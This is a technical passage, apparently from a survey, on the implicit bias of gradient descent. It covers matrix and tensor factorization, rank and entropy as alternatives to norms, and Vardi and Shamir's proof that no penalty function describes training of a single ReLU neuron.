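‖W(t)‖ ≥ A/√ℓ(t) − B.

Over the same run, the effective rank is at most 1 + 10√ℓ(t), where the 10 is rounded, and the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix is at most 3√(2ℓ(t)). The constants A and B depend only on the norm. For the nuclear norm, A is 0.71 and B is 8.

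| Loss ℓ | Minimum size of a | Minimum nuclear norm | Maximum effective rank | Maximum distance to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 98 | 92 | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 998 | 992 | 1.007 | 0.003 |

If the loss converges to zero, every norm therefore goes to infinity while the effective rank goes to 1. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does converge to zero at depth 2 when the product matrix starts at α times the identity, with α at most 1. For other depths and initializations, they relied on experiments.

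The condition on the determinant holds with probability one half for common random initializations. If the entries of a square matrix are drawn independently from continuous distributions that are symmetric about zero, changing the sign of its first row leaves its distribution unchanged and reverses the sign of its determinant. Both signs are therefore equally likely, and the determinant is zero with probability zero. The same holds for a product of independent factors if at least one of them is drawn this way. Scaling down the initialization doesn't change the probability, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number preserves the sign of its determinant.

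This proved a conjecture that Arora and colleagues had proposed in opposition to the nuclear norm conjecture. It states that for every norm, there is some completion problem on which training with small steps from a small initialization does not ensure the minimum norm. Razin and Cohen found a single problem that is a counterexample for every norm, and on it the norms grow without bound.

### A version with a finite answer

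Razin and Cohen acknowledged that this example doesn't formally refute the nuclear norm conjecture, because the solution lies at infinity.

Their Theorem 2 covers problems in which the off-diagonal entries are any nonzero numbers z and z′ and the bottom right entry is any number ε. The determinant must start with the same sign as z·z′, which again has probability one half. The lower bound on a norm then becomes

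‖W(t)‖ ≥ A|z·z′|/(|ε| + √(2ℓ(t))) − B,

with constants that again don't depend on time. If ε is 0, the norms still go to infinity for any nonzero z and z′. If ε isn't 0, the bound stays finite as the loss vanishes, and it is larger for smaller ε. Similar bounds hold when the unknown entry is in any of the other three positions.

Suppose that the known entries are 1, 1 and 0.1. The general constants guarantee only a nuclear norm of at least 2, which is too loose to be useful here, but the determinant gives a sharper bound. At a solution with unknown entry a, the determinant is 0.1a − 1, so a run that keeps a positive determinant and converges to zero loss must end with a at least 10. The nuclear norm is then a + 0.1, which is at least 10.1. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at a = 0.1, where the singular values are 1.1 and 0.9. The Frobenius norm is also at least 10.1, although its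 smallest possible value is about 1.42, at a = 0. At a = 10 the matrix has rank 1.

This problem is the same as Li, Luo and Lyu's Example 5.9 with R = 10, after dividing their entries by 10 and reversing the order of the rows and columns. Their analysis implies that, as the starting scale goes to zero, a typical run leads to a = 10 whatever the sign of the determinant. But getting close to that limit requires an impractically small start. At depth 2, the product would have to start at about 10⁻²¹ for its second component to be only 1% of the first when the first reaches size 1. The argument from the determinant covers only half of the runs, but for those it works at any starting scale.

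When ε > 0, a single dataset no longer excludes every norm. For example, with ε = 0.1, the endpoint a = 10 minimizes the norm |w₁₁ − 10w₁₂| + |w₁₂| + |w₂₁| + |w₂₂|. Lowering ε to 0.01 excludes this norm because it forces a to be at least 100. For any given norm, a small enough ε excludes it, but only ε = 0 excludes all norms with the same data.

### Runs with a negative determinant, and larger matrices

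The theorem doesn't apply to the half of the runs that start with a negative determinant, and some of these behave in the opposite way. If the product starts at α times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with balanced factors, training only rescales the product, which ends at a = 0, where every Schatten norm is minimal and the effective rank is maximal. The claim that training minimizes a norm still fails, because it would have to hold in all or nearly all runs. But these runs are also evidence against the alternative claim that training minimizes rank, at least as a claim about every start.

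Razin and Cohen extended the negative result to d×d matrices by keeping the 2×2 problem in the top left corner and placing ones on the rest of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Only the top left entry is unknown and every solution has determinant −1, so a positive determinant at the start of training again forces that entry to infinity. Such problems exist at every size, but the construction doesn't show how common they are when many entries are missing.

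The larger version also shows a weakness of the effective rank. The d − 2 additional singular values are all 1 at every solution, so for d = 10 the solutions approach rank 9 and no lower. Yet as a grows, one singular value becomes much larger than the others and the effective rank falls from 10 to 1. The effective rank here measures how much the largest singular value dominates, so a matrix with effective rank close to 1 can still be far from any matrix of rank 1.

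### The assumption of balance

Independent random factors are only approximately balanced. Let δ be the largest nuclear norm among the differences W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ. Gradient flow conserves δ. Razin and Cohen proved that, for small enough δ, the bounds of Theorem 1 hold for a limited time, or until the norms are large and the effective rank is low. The time limit and the norm threshold grow only as powers of ln(1/δ) at depth 2, but as powers of 1/δ at depth 3 or more.

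The theorem requires δ to be below e^(−8×10¹³) at depth 2 and below about 10⁻⁶⁸² at depth 3. These constants are not optimized, but better constants alone wouldn't make the theorem cover ordinary small initializations. If the entries of the factors have size s, then δ is on the order of s², and the largest δ that the theorem allows shrinks much faster than that as s goes to zero.

At depth 2, let the product be UVᵀ, and let G be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is minus the gradient at zero. While the entries are small, P = U + GV grows in proportion to e^t and U − GV shrinks, so the product approaches PPᵀG/4. The determinant of this matrix is negative whenever P has rank 2, which happens with probability one if the factors are random and independent. From a small enough independent start, the determinant of the product therefore becomes negative before training fits the data,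 whatever its initial sign. After that, a need not go to infinity. A balanced start with a positive determinant avoids this sign change because its P has rank 1. The figure of one half therefore depends on balance and does not carry over to small independent starts at depth 2.

### The experiments

Razin and Cohen tested the prediction with ordinary gradient descent on factorizations of depth 2, 3 and 4, using both balanced and independent random starts. They redrew each start until its determinant was positive, which took two attempts on average, so the results cover only starts with a positive determinant. Training stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁴ or after 5 million steps.

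The experiments at depths 2 and 3 used learning rates from 0.06 down to 0.0009, and standard deviations for the product's initial entries from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁷. Depth 4 was more sensitive to the learning rate, so those experiments used learning rates from 0.006 down to 0.001, and standard deviations from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵.

The unknown entry grew in absolute value as the loss fell, as the theorem predicts. All runs at first followed the same curve of entry size against loss, then left it at different points, after which the effect was weaker. Greater depth, balanced initialization, smaller initialization and smaller steps all strengthened the effect, and the largest difference was between depth 2 and depth 3. The calculation for independent factors is consistent with the weaker effect at depth 2. Even balanced runs can leave the curve, because gradient descent with finite steps generally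 breaks the balance immediately, whereas gradient flow would conserve it.

At depth 3, they also found the effect in larger and rectangular matrices and in problems with the unknown entry in other positions. When they moved the bottom right entry away from 0, the unknown entry grew less, in line with Theorem 2.

### What the theorem excludes

For runs that meet its conditions, the theorem rules out the minimization of any norm or quasi-norm of the product matrix, even one chosen after seeing the data and the outcome. No such result is possible for linear classifiers, because every separating direction minimizes some norm. In these runs, training doesn't minimize a norm even up to a constant factor, because the norm eventually exceeds any multiple of its smallest value. Training doesn't minimize the size of the factors either. In a balanced network of depth L, the sum of all squared parameters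 is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of the product, which also goes to infinity.

The theorem doesn't exclude penalty functions that stay bounded, or even fall, as a goes to infinity. Effective rank and distance to rank 1 are two examples, and both approach their infimum over the solutions along the runs in the theorem. Rank itself doesn't distinguish between the solutions of the original problem, which all have rank 2.

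Razin and Cohen concluded that minimizing rank might be a more useful interpretation than minimizing a norm, and supported this with experiments on tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), extended this interpretation to some nonlinear networks. The theorem alone supports the narrower conclusion that rank describes this problem better than any norm when the start is balanced and its determinant is positive.

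Razin and Cohen also wrote that, in their view, norms can't explain implicit regularization in matrix factorization, "let alone in deep learning altogether". A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that one kind of norm describes the training of every network. But a norm can still describe the training of particular architectures, as the ℓ1 norm does for diagonal networks whose initial weights are very small.

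## Rank and entropy as replacements for norms

Based on their two-by-two problem, Razin and Cohen proposed that many kinds of networks minimize some notion of rank for the function they compute, and that this may explain why they do well on new data. Testing this requires a definition of rank for networks whose functions are not matrices, and evidence that training reaches low rank in those networks too. A separate proposal concerns linear networks trained with noise. The noise favors matrices that many different weight settings produce, and an entropy measures how many such settings there are.

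### Searching for low rank locally

Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear measurements is NP-hard, so gradient descent presumably does not find it in every case within a reasonable number of steps. Razin and Cohen instead describe gradient descent as searching for low rank locally. It does this because large singular values grow faster than small ones, as Arora and colleagues derived.

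The result of a local search can depend on where it starts. *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (Menon, 2024) considers a 2×2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both 1 and whose off-diagonal entries, b and c, are unknown. The solutions with bc = 1 have rank 1. In simulations from random starts, training was attracted to these solutions, and the endpoints clustered around the matrix of four ones. Menon lists proving convergence to rank 1 from suitable starts as an open problem.

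Such a proof can't cover every starting point. If W starts at half the identity, it ends at the identity, which has rank 2, much as in the earlier problem with diagonal entries 2 and 1. If W starts near the identity, it also ends near it, because the loss there is already small and training moves W only a short distance. Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) note in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* that no known method identifies the limit of training for such problems, even for 2×2 matrices.

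Rank also jumps between whole numbers, so a matrix of rank 2 can lie arbitrarily close to one of rank 1. The sum of σ^p over the singular values σ, which is the Schatten-p quasi-norm raised to the power p, avoids these jumps and tends to the rank as p shrinks to 0. But in Razin and Cohen's problem, every one of these sums is smallest when the unknown entry a is 0. At a = 100 the sum is 10.1 for p = 1/2, 2.22 for p = 0.1 and 2.002 for p = 0.01, compared with 2 at a = 0. Lowering p narrows the gap, but minimizing the sum still gives a = 0, whereas a goes to infinity in the runs in their theorem.

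Other smooth substitutes for rank favor large a. The sum of σ²/(σ² + δ²) roughly counts the singular values above a threshold δ and approaches the rank as δ shrinks to 0. With δ = 0.1, it is 1.98 at a = 0 and 1.01 at a = 100. With δ = 0.001, it is still 1.99 at a = 100 and falls substantially only when a reaches the thousands. So two functions that approximate rank order the same solutions in opposite ways, and there is no reason based on rank to prefer either. Arora and colleagues' commuting measurements are evidence against both functions, because training on them ended at a matrix with two singular values of 1 although a rank-1 matrix also fitted the data.

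### Tensor rank and the completion experiments

The *order* of a tensor is the number of its indices, so a matrix has order 2. The outer product of three vectors u, v and w is the order-3 tensor with entries u_i·v_j·w_k. The *rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. For matrices, this is the usual rank.

A tensor factorization of order N represents a tensor as a sum of R terms, each the outer product of N vectors. All the vectors are trained by gradient descent on the observed entries. Razin and Cohen set R high enough that the sum can equal any tensor, so the model doesn't limit the rank. For an 8×8×8 tensor, 64 terms always suffice, one for each pair of values of the first two indices.

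They generated random rank-1 tensors with eight positions along each index, of order 3 (512 entries) and order 4 (4,096 entries), and ran further tests with higher ranks. A rank-1 tensor of order 3 can be specified with only 24 numbers. They drew random sets of observed entries, of various sizes, from each tensor and trained the factorization from small random initial values, repeating each task with different ones. They reduced the initial scale until further reductions made no noticeable difference. They compared the results with the solution that puts zeros in every unobserved position, which is where gradient descent directly on the entries ends if it starts at zero.

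The trained factorizations had low rank and reconstructed the original tensors accurately, and this tendency was stronger with smaller initializations. But the solution used for comparison is a weak baseline because it ignores the unobserved entries. As in the early matrix experiments, accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show whether training minimizes rank or a norm.

Rank is also harder to work with for tensors than for matrices. Computing a tensor's rank is NP-hard in general, so Razin and Cohen could only estimate the ranks of their solutions numerically. Some rank-3 tensors are also limits of rank-2 tensors, whereas a limit of rank-2 matrices always has rank 2 or less. For example, let e and f be perpendicular unit vectors, and let T be the sum of the three outer products that contain e twice and f once. T has rank 3. Subtracting the outer product of three copies of e from the outer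 product of three copies of e + εf, then dividing by ε, gives a rank-2 tensor that differs from T by an amount of order ε. As ε shrinks, the two terms grow without limit while their sum stays bounded.

### The networks that tensor factorizations represent

Razin and Cohen studied tensors because tensors correspond to a nonlinear network called a *convolutional arithmetic circuit*. The network takes N inputs, each with a fixed number of possible values. Each of its R hidden channels looks up one weight per input and multiplies the N weights together, and the output is the sum over the channels. For the inputs (i₁, …, i_N), the output is the tensor entry at that position. The observed entries are the training examples, and the rank of the tensor is the smallest number of channels that can compute the same function.

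Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021) supplied a theory for this model in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*. Suppose that the N vectors of one outer product all have the same length, a condition that gradient flow preserves. Let σ be the size of the outer product, and γ the rate at which the loss falls if we lengthen it without turning it. Then

dσ/dt = N·σ^(2−2/N)·γ.

This is the equation that Arora and colleagues found for the singular values of a deep matrix factorization, with the order N in place of the depth L. Large components therefore outgrow small ones, as in the matrix case. Razin, Maman and Cohen proved, under assumptions about the loss and the initialization, that training from a small enough initialization stays close to the path of a rank-1 tensor. This result resembles the first phase of Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It does not imply that the final tensor always has the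 lowest possible rank.

They also found that predictors of low tensor rank fitted standard image datasets much better than random data. Whether low-rank functions fit real data is a separate question from which solution training selects, but a preference for low rank helps on new inputs only if a low-rank function describes the data.

In 2022 they extended the theory to *hierarchical tensor factorization*, which represents a deep convolutional network with multiplication as its nonlinearity. The network combines neighboring inputs in small groups, then combines the groups, instead of multiplying all N factors at once. Its hierarchical rank is a list of ranks, one for each place where groups combine. Products of weight vectors grow by the same kind of equation as before, so small products again grow more slowly than large ones, and training tends toward low hierarchical rank.

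For these networks, low hierarchical rank means that the output depends only weakly on interactions between distant groups of inputs. For example, the function g(x₁, x₂)·h(x₃, x₄) has rank 1 across the split between the two pairs of inputs. Training is therefore biased toward *locality*. To test this, Razin, Maman and Cohen trained ordinary convolutional networks with a penalty that discourages locality, and performance improved on image tasks that require relating distant regions. The improvement suggests that the bias also exists in practical networks, and shows that it can hurt performance.

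### ReLU networks with two layers

Rank can mean several things in a ReLU network, and researchers have mostly studied the rank of the weight matrices. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that for most datasets of two examples, in a sense they make precise, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network does not minimize this rank, even approximately. They confirmed this in experiments.

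For example, take the inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), which form an angle of 127 degrees, and let the target outputs y₁ and y₂ be any two vectors of length 1. A hidden weight matrix of rank 1 is enough to fit them. If its rows are (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the first unit outputs 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, and the second does the reverse. Output weights y₁ and y₂ then produce the targets.

Gradient flow tends to reach a different solution. A unit active only on x₁ receives a gradient only from x₁, so its weights move along x₁. Because the angle between the inputs exceeds 90 degrees, growth along x₁ lowers the unit's score on x₂, and the unit stays inactive there. Suppose one unit starts with small weights along x₁ and output weights along y₁, and a second starts with small weights along x₂ and output weights along y₂. The units then grow independently, and the hidden matrix ends with rows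 (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). This matrix has rank 2 and singular values 1.26 and 0.63. These starting weights are specially chosen, but with random starting weights, about 35% of the units are active on x₁ alone and another 35% on x₂ alone.

In this example, training reaches a smaller parameter norm than the rank-1 solution allows. The squared parameters add up to 4 at the end of training, while the rank-1 solution needs at least 4.47. In Razin and Cohen's matrix problem, minimizing a norm also conflicted with approaching low rank, but training moved toward low rank. So neither minimizing a norm nor minimizing rank describes training in both problems.

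### Low rank in very deep networks

Timor and colleagues also proved positive results for ReLU networks that are deep enough, but these concern solutions with the smallest parameter norm. A simplified version of the argument starts by assuming that the labels are nonnegative, that some input of length at most 1 has a label of at least 1, and that a k-layer network fits the data with each layer's Frobenius norm at most B.

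1. We can make this network deeper without changing its outputs on the training data by adding layers with a single unit of weight 1. Rescaling the layers so that all have the same norm gives a network of K layers, each with Frobenius norm at most B^(k/K).
2. In the K-layer solution with the smallest parameter norm, all layers also have equal Frobenius norms, because otherwise rescaling would make the total smaller. These norms are therefore at most B^(k/K) too.
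3. A layer can lengthen its input by at most its largest singular value. An input of length at most 1 has an output of at least 1, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is at least 1.

The geometric mean, across layers, of the ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its largest singular value is therefore at most B^(k/K). A ratio of exactly 1 means that the layer has rank 1. With B = 3 and k = 3, the bound is 1.39 for 10 layers, 1.12 for 30 and 1.03 for 100.

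The argument applies to training with a weak penalty on the squared parameters, if training finds the global minimum. For the logistic loss without a penalty, it applies if the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction. But Vardi and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks the limit may not even be a local optimum of the margin problem. In these results, low rank follows from minimizing the parameter norm, so they do not show that rank can replace norms where norm minimization fails.

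Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defined a rank for the function that a network computes. The definition uses the smallest sum of squared parameters with which a network of depth L can represent the function. For a linear network, this minimum is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of the matrix it computes, and dividing it by L gives the rank in the limit of infinite depth. Jacot showed that for fully connected ReLU networks, the minimum divided by L also has a limit, which lies between two natural definitions of rank.

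- The *Jacobian rank* is the largest rank that the matrix of the function's derivatives has at any input.
- The *bottleneck rank* is the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can pass. For example, a function from 100 inputs to 100 outputs has bottleneck rank 1 if we can compute all its outputs from a single number, which may itself be a nonlinear function of the inputs.

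This rank is a property of the function, not of one weight matrix. Jacot also found that in a very deep network, the global minimum of the penalized loss has a rank of approximately 1, even if the true function has a higher rank. Jacot argued that an intermediate range of depths recovers the true rank, and that this range grows with the number of training examples. Like Timor and colleagues' argument about depth, the theory describes the minimum of a penalized problem, and we would still need to show that training finds it.

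### Counting the weights behind a matrix

A deep linear network can compute the same matrix W with many different settings of its factors. In *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, Menon and Yu (2025) calculated the volume of the set of these settings for balanced networks with L factors of size d×d. If W has singular values σ_i, every factor has singular values σ_i^(1/L). An orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) remains free between neighboring layers, because one layer can apply it and the next can undo it.

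The weight settings that give W form a set of finite volume, and the logarithm of that volume is the *Boltzmann entropy* of W:

S(W) = (L − 1)·ln c_d + ½ Σ ln[(σ_i² − σ_j²)/(σ_i^(2/L) − σ_j^(2/L))].

The sum runs over all pairs i < j, and c_d is the volume of the set of d×d orthogonal matrices. The theorem assumes that W has full rank and distinct singular values, and the case of equal singular values follows by taking limits. This entropy counts weight settings, while the entropy inside the effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. It also differs from the entropy-like penalty of diagonal networks.

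We can check the formula by hand for two layers of 2×2 matrices. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Qᵀ leaves W₂W₁ unchanged for every orthogonal Q. As Q turns through a full rotation, the weights trace a circle whose radius is the norm of the whole weight vector, √(2(σ₁ + σ₂)). Reflections add a second circle of the same size. The total length of the two circles is therefore a constant times √(σ₁ + σ₂), so the entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of the nuclear norm, σ₁ + σ₂. This matches the formula, since (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(σ₁ − σ₂) = σ₁ + σ₂.

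### How noise turns the entropy into a penalty

Suppose that small random disturbances move the weights along this set. One disturbance replaces W₁ by (I + εA)W₁ and W₂ by W₂(I − εA), where A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first layer rotates slightly and the second nearly undoes the rotation, so W is unchanged to first order in ε. But A² = −I, so the new product is exactly (1 + ε²)W. Positive and negative ε both enlarge W, so their effects don't cancel. On average, the random disturbances push W toward matrices that a larger set of weight settings produces.

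Menon and Yu express this effect by adding the entropy to the loss E. The end matrix then follows gradient flow, in the geometry of the balanced network, on the *free energy*

F_β(W) = E(W) − S(W)/β.

Here β is the inverse temperature, which is larger for weaker noise. The entropy enters with a minus sign, so training lowers the free energy by reducing the loss or by moving to a matrix that more weight settings produce. The entropy term looks like the kind of penalty researchers were looking for. It comes from the network's structure and depends on depth and width but not on the data.

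### What the entropy predicts about singular values

The entropy does not favor low rank, as the table shows for two 2×2 matrices with nuclear norm 2. One has singular values 1 and 1, and the other has singular values close to 2 and 0. The table gives the volume of the set of weight settings that produce each matrix, divided by c_d^(L−1).

| Depth L | Singular values 1 and 1 | Singular values 2 and nearly 0 |
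|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.87 |

The volumes are equal at depth 2. At greater depths the full-rank matrix has more weight settings, and the difference grows with depth. If a loss only required the nuclear norm to be 2, weak noise would select the matrix with equal singular values at every depth of 3 or more. Depth has the opposite effect in the equations of Arora and colleagues, where it widens the gap between large and small singular values.

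Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this prediction. They consider losses that depend only on the singular values, in the form g(Σf(σ_i)) with f convex and g nondecreasing. The free energy then has exactly one equilibrium for the singular values, and all of them are equal there. For the loss (1/p)Σσ_i^p, the common value is

σ\* = [(d − 1)(1 − 1/L)/(2β)]^(1/p).

For example, with p = 2, d = 10, L = 3 and β = 100, all ten singular values settle at 0.17. Without noise, they would all shrink to zero. The equilibrium matrix is σ\* times an orthogonal matrix determined by the initialization. Near equilibrium, differences between the singular values decay more slowly than a deviation from σ\* that they all share.

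The result surprised Chen and colleagues because similar formulas describe the eigenvalues of random matrices, which repel each other. For those matrices, the entropy contains the logarithm of the distance between two eigenvalues and falls to minus infinity when they meet. In the formula for linear networks, a difference of singular values appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the two cancel. Menon's earlier survey had described the entropy term as an analogue of electrical repulsion between singular values, but the calculation showed no repulsion.

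### Noise in theory and noise in training

The loss in matrix completion depends on particular entries, not only on singular values. Menon and Yu conjectured that when many matrices have zero loss, as in matrix completion, gradient descent ends at the limit of the free energy's minimizers as the noise goes to zero. Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

The conjecture can't hold in this form for the two-by-two problems, because the free energy has no minimizer. In Razin and Cohen's problem at depth 2, the entropy of a zero-loss matrix is a constant plus a quarter of ln(a² + 4). This grows without limit as a grows, so F_β has no lower bound for any β. The same happens in Menon's problem when b and c grow together. In that problem, the matrix of four ones and the identity have the same entropy at depth 2, and the identity has more at greater depths. The entropy therefore doesn't explain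 why simulations end near the matrix of four ones.

Even where an equilibrium exists, the formula describes an idealized noisy version of training. The underlying equations apply random motion to balanced weights, and the entropy comes from motion along the set of weights that give the same W. Training on random subsets of examples produces noise that, to first order, has no component along this set, because the loss on any example depends on the weights only through W and its gradient is therefore perpendicular to every direction that leaves W unchanged. Menon and Yu say their work does not yet include stochastic gradient descent, and Menon suggests rounding errors in the computer as a possible physical source of the noise in the equations.

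Rounding errors are tiny, and the push from the entropy is proportional to 1/β, so the entropy takes a time proportional to β to change W noticeably. In an ordinary training run with small errors, the loss would determine nearly all of the motion, and the entropy would matter only over much longer times.

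## A single ReLU neuron that no penalty function describes

Razin and Cohen's matrix problem rules out norms as a description of the implicit bias, but not rank. Like rank, the entropy for deep linear networks is a function that does not depend on the data. Vardi and Shamir showed that no fixed function of the weights describes the implicit bias for a single ReLU neuron. The neuron computes σ(w·x), where w is its weight vector and σ(z) = max(0, z), and training minimizes half the sum of the squared errors. Their problem has three weights and three examples, and training ends at a finite solution.

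The analysis starts with strictly increasing activations, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. These activations have inverses, so the neuron fits an example if and only if w·x = σ⁻¹(y). The zero-loss solutions are therefore those of a linear regression with transformed targets. The gradient for each example is still a multiple of its input, so the span argument for linear regression carries over. If training reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the initial weights.

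ReLU has an inverse only for positive outputs. If the target is positive, w·x must equal it, as before, but if the target is zero, w·x can be zero or any negative number. When every target is positive, the span argument still works, so training that starts at w = 0 and reaches zero loss ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. A counterexample therefore needs at least one target of zero.

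### How an example changes the weights before it drops out

The first two inputs are (3, −1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), with targets 16 and 18. The third is (0, g, g) with target 0, where g is a positive number we can vary. Fitting the first two examples requires w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. Fitting the third requires g(w₂ + w₃) to be zero or negative, so w₃ must be at most 1. Every (5, −1, s) with s at most 0 has zero loss for all such g, and the shortest of these vectors has s = 0.

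Training is gradient flow from w = 0. Vardi and Shamir set the slope of ReLU at zero to 1, because with a slope of 0 the weights would never leave the origin.

1. At first the weights move in the direction 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0). So w₂ rises, although it has to end at −1.
2. The neuron's output on the third example, g(w₂ + w₃), becomes positive. Its target is 0, so the error pushes w₂ and w₃ down, each at speed g²(w₂ + w₃).
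3. Later the first two examples pull w₂ down toward −1. When w₂ + w₃ reaches zero, the neuron switches off for the third example, which then stops contributing to the gradient.
4. The first two inputs have 0 as their third entry, so w₃ no longer changes.

While the third example is active, w₃ can only decrease, and otherwise it stays fixed. For every positive g, w₃ therefore ends below zero, so training does not reach the shortest solution. If g is 0, the third input is the zero vector and w₃ stays at 0.

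| g | Final w₃ | Euclidean norm of w | Output for the new input (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.099 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 5.099 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 5.100 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −0.21 | 5.103 | 0.21 |
| very large | −0.23 | 5.104 | 0.23 |

Vardi and Shamir proved narrow intervals around the values for g = 1, 2 and 5. The last row follows from solving the same equations in the limit of large g.

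With a leaky ReLU, the third example would never drop out. The neuron's output on it would have to be exactly zero, so (5, −1, 1) would be the only solution for every positive g. But training would take a long time to reach it. With a slope of 0.01 and g = 5, the weights would first follow almost the same path as with ReLU. Then w₃ would rise from about −0.21 to 1, roughly 1,500 times more slowly than the slowest part of the fit to the other two examples.

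### Why the penalty must be constant

Suppose training always ends at a solution that minimizes some penalty function R of the weights among all zero-loss solutions. The proof shows that R must then take the same value at every nonzero weight vector.

1. With g = 0, training ends at (5, −1, 0), so no (5, −1, s) with negative s has a lower R. With g = 5, training ends at s ≈ −0.21, so R is also lowest there. The two points therefore have equal R, and no point farther along the line has a lower one.
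2. If we rotate all the inputs, the whole training path rotates with them. If we multiply the targets by a positive number, the path grows by the same factor. Step 1 therefore applies to every nonzero w. Moving away from w at a right angle by about 0.041 times its length leaves R unchanged, and moving any other distance at a right angle never lowers R.
3. Take two vectors of the same length that are less than about 4.7 degrees apart. Some third point is one such right-angle move away from both, so R is equal at the two vectors. (If they are closer than 4.7 degrees, this point lies outside their plane, so the argument needs three dimensions.) About 40 such steps connect any two vectors of equal length, so R can depend only on length.
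4. Each right-angle move lengthens the vector by about 0.085% without changing R, so about 800 moves double its length. By step 2, R is never lower at a longer vector. It therefore can't rise and fall between two lengths where it is equal, and so it is the same at all lengths.

The numbers come from the endpoint for g = 5, but any positive g would work. The argument also holds for more than three weights, since we can pad the inputs with zeros. The origin is an exception because w = 0 fits the data only if every target is zero, and in that case gradient flow from zero stays there. R can therefore be lower at the origin without contradicting any run.

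The proof doesn't assume that R is continuous, convex or related to size. It therefore excludes the number of nonzero weights, any entropy of the weights, and any other formula that takes only the weights as input. Razin and Cohen excluded fewer functions, but they needed only one dataset. This proof has to compare datasets, because for any one value of g, the distance to the endpoint of training is a penalty that works. That penalty is uninformative because it is defined using the endpoint, as is a penalty that is 0 at the endpoint and 1 elsewhere.

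The theorem is about exact minimization. In the table, the endpoint's norm exceeds the smallest possible norm by less than 0.2%, so for these data, minimizing the Euclidean norm describes the endpoint closely but not exactly.

### A bound that holds for every dataset

Vardi and Shamir's positive result is that a run from zero ends with a Euclidean norm at most twice the smallest possible. The proof is short and works for any activation that never decreases, including ReLU.

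Let u be any zero-loss solution. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance from w to u changes at a rate of minus the sum, over the examples, of

(σ(w·x) − σ(u·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − u·x).

Since σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, and the slope σ′ is never negative. So every term is zero or positive, and the distance to u never grows. If training starts at zero and ends at w\*, then ‖w\* − u‖ is at most ‖u‖, and by the triangle inequality ‖w\*‖ is at most 2‖u‖. Choosing the shortest u gives the factor of two. If training starts elsewhere, the same bound holds for distances from the starting point.

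For the problem above, the factor of two allows any s down to −8.8, although s never goes below −0.23 in training. The same proof gives a tighter bound if we apply it to every zero-loss solution instead of only the shortest. With g = 5, this leaves values of s between −4.2 and 0, still a wide range.

The bound also assumes that training reaches zero loss, which isn't guaranteed. Lee, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks*, studied when it does, for nonnegative inputs and positive targets. Because the targets are positive, the neuron can't fit an example while it is switched off for that input. It switches off for an input x when w crosses the plane w·x = 0, which is at a distance of y/‖x‖ from any zero-loss solution. The distance from w to that solution never grows during training, so if w starts active on x and closer to the solution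 than y/‖x‖, the neuron stays active on x. If this holds for every example, training is identical to linear regression from the same start. A start at zero never meets the condition, because its distance to the solution is the solution's norm, which is at least y/‖x‖.

### One hidden neuron

A network with one hidden neuron computes v·σ(w·x), where w and v are both trained. As in linear networks, gradient flow keeps the difference between the layers' squared norms, here ‖w‖² − v², constant. If training starts at w = 0 with a tiny positive v, it ends with v almost equal to ‖w‖, so (‖w‖² − v²)² is a valid penalty in the limit as the initial v goes to zero.

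Vardi and Shamir argued that this balance between the layers is the only bias a penalty can express. A balanced pair is determined by the product u = vw, and the network fits the data if and only if a single neuron with weights u does. They trained the network on the same three examples with g = 0 and g = 5. If the two runs again end at different points (5, −1, s), the four steps of the earlier proof apply to u, and any penalty must be constant on the balanced parameters, except at zero.

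This conclusion assumes, without proof, that the third entry of the endpoint for g = 5 stays negative as the starting value of v shrinks to zero. They based this assumption on simulations with six starting values from 1 down to 10⁻⁵. In each run, gradient descent reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵, and the third entry seemed to settle at a negative number. The earlier reasoning also supports the assumption, since w₃ can still only fall while the third example is active.

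The result rules out a single penalty that covers networks of every width and favors small norms or sparse weights, because that penalty would have to show the same preference when there is only one hidden neuron. The result doesn't by itself rule out a penalty that applies only to wider networks. According to Vardi, an explicit penalty exists for the network with one hidden neuron if it uses leaky ReLU. As with the single neuron, the difficulty arises because ReLU outputs zero for every negative input.

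### Perpendicular inputs

The theorem depends on comparing all datasets, so a penalty may still exist for a restricted class of data. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, found one for inputs perpendicular to one another. They trained both layers of a network with one hidden layer, from a random balanced start. As the scale of the starting weights shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches a zero-loss solution with the smallest possible sum of squared parameters.

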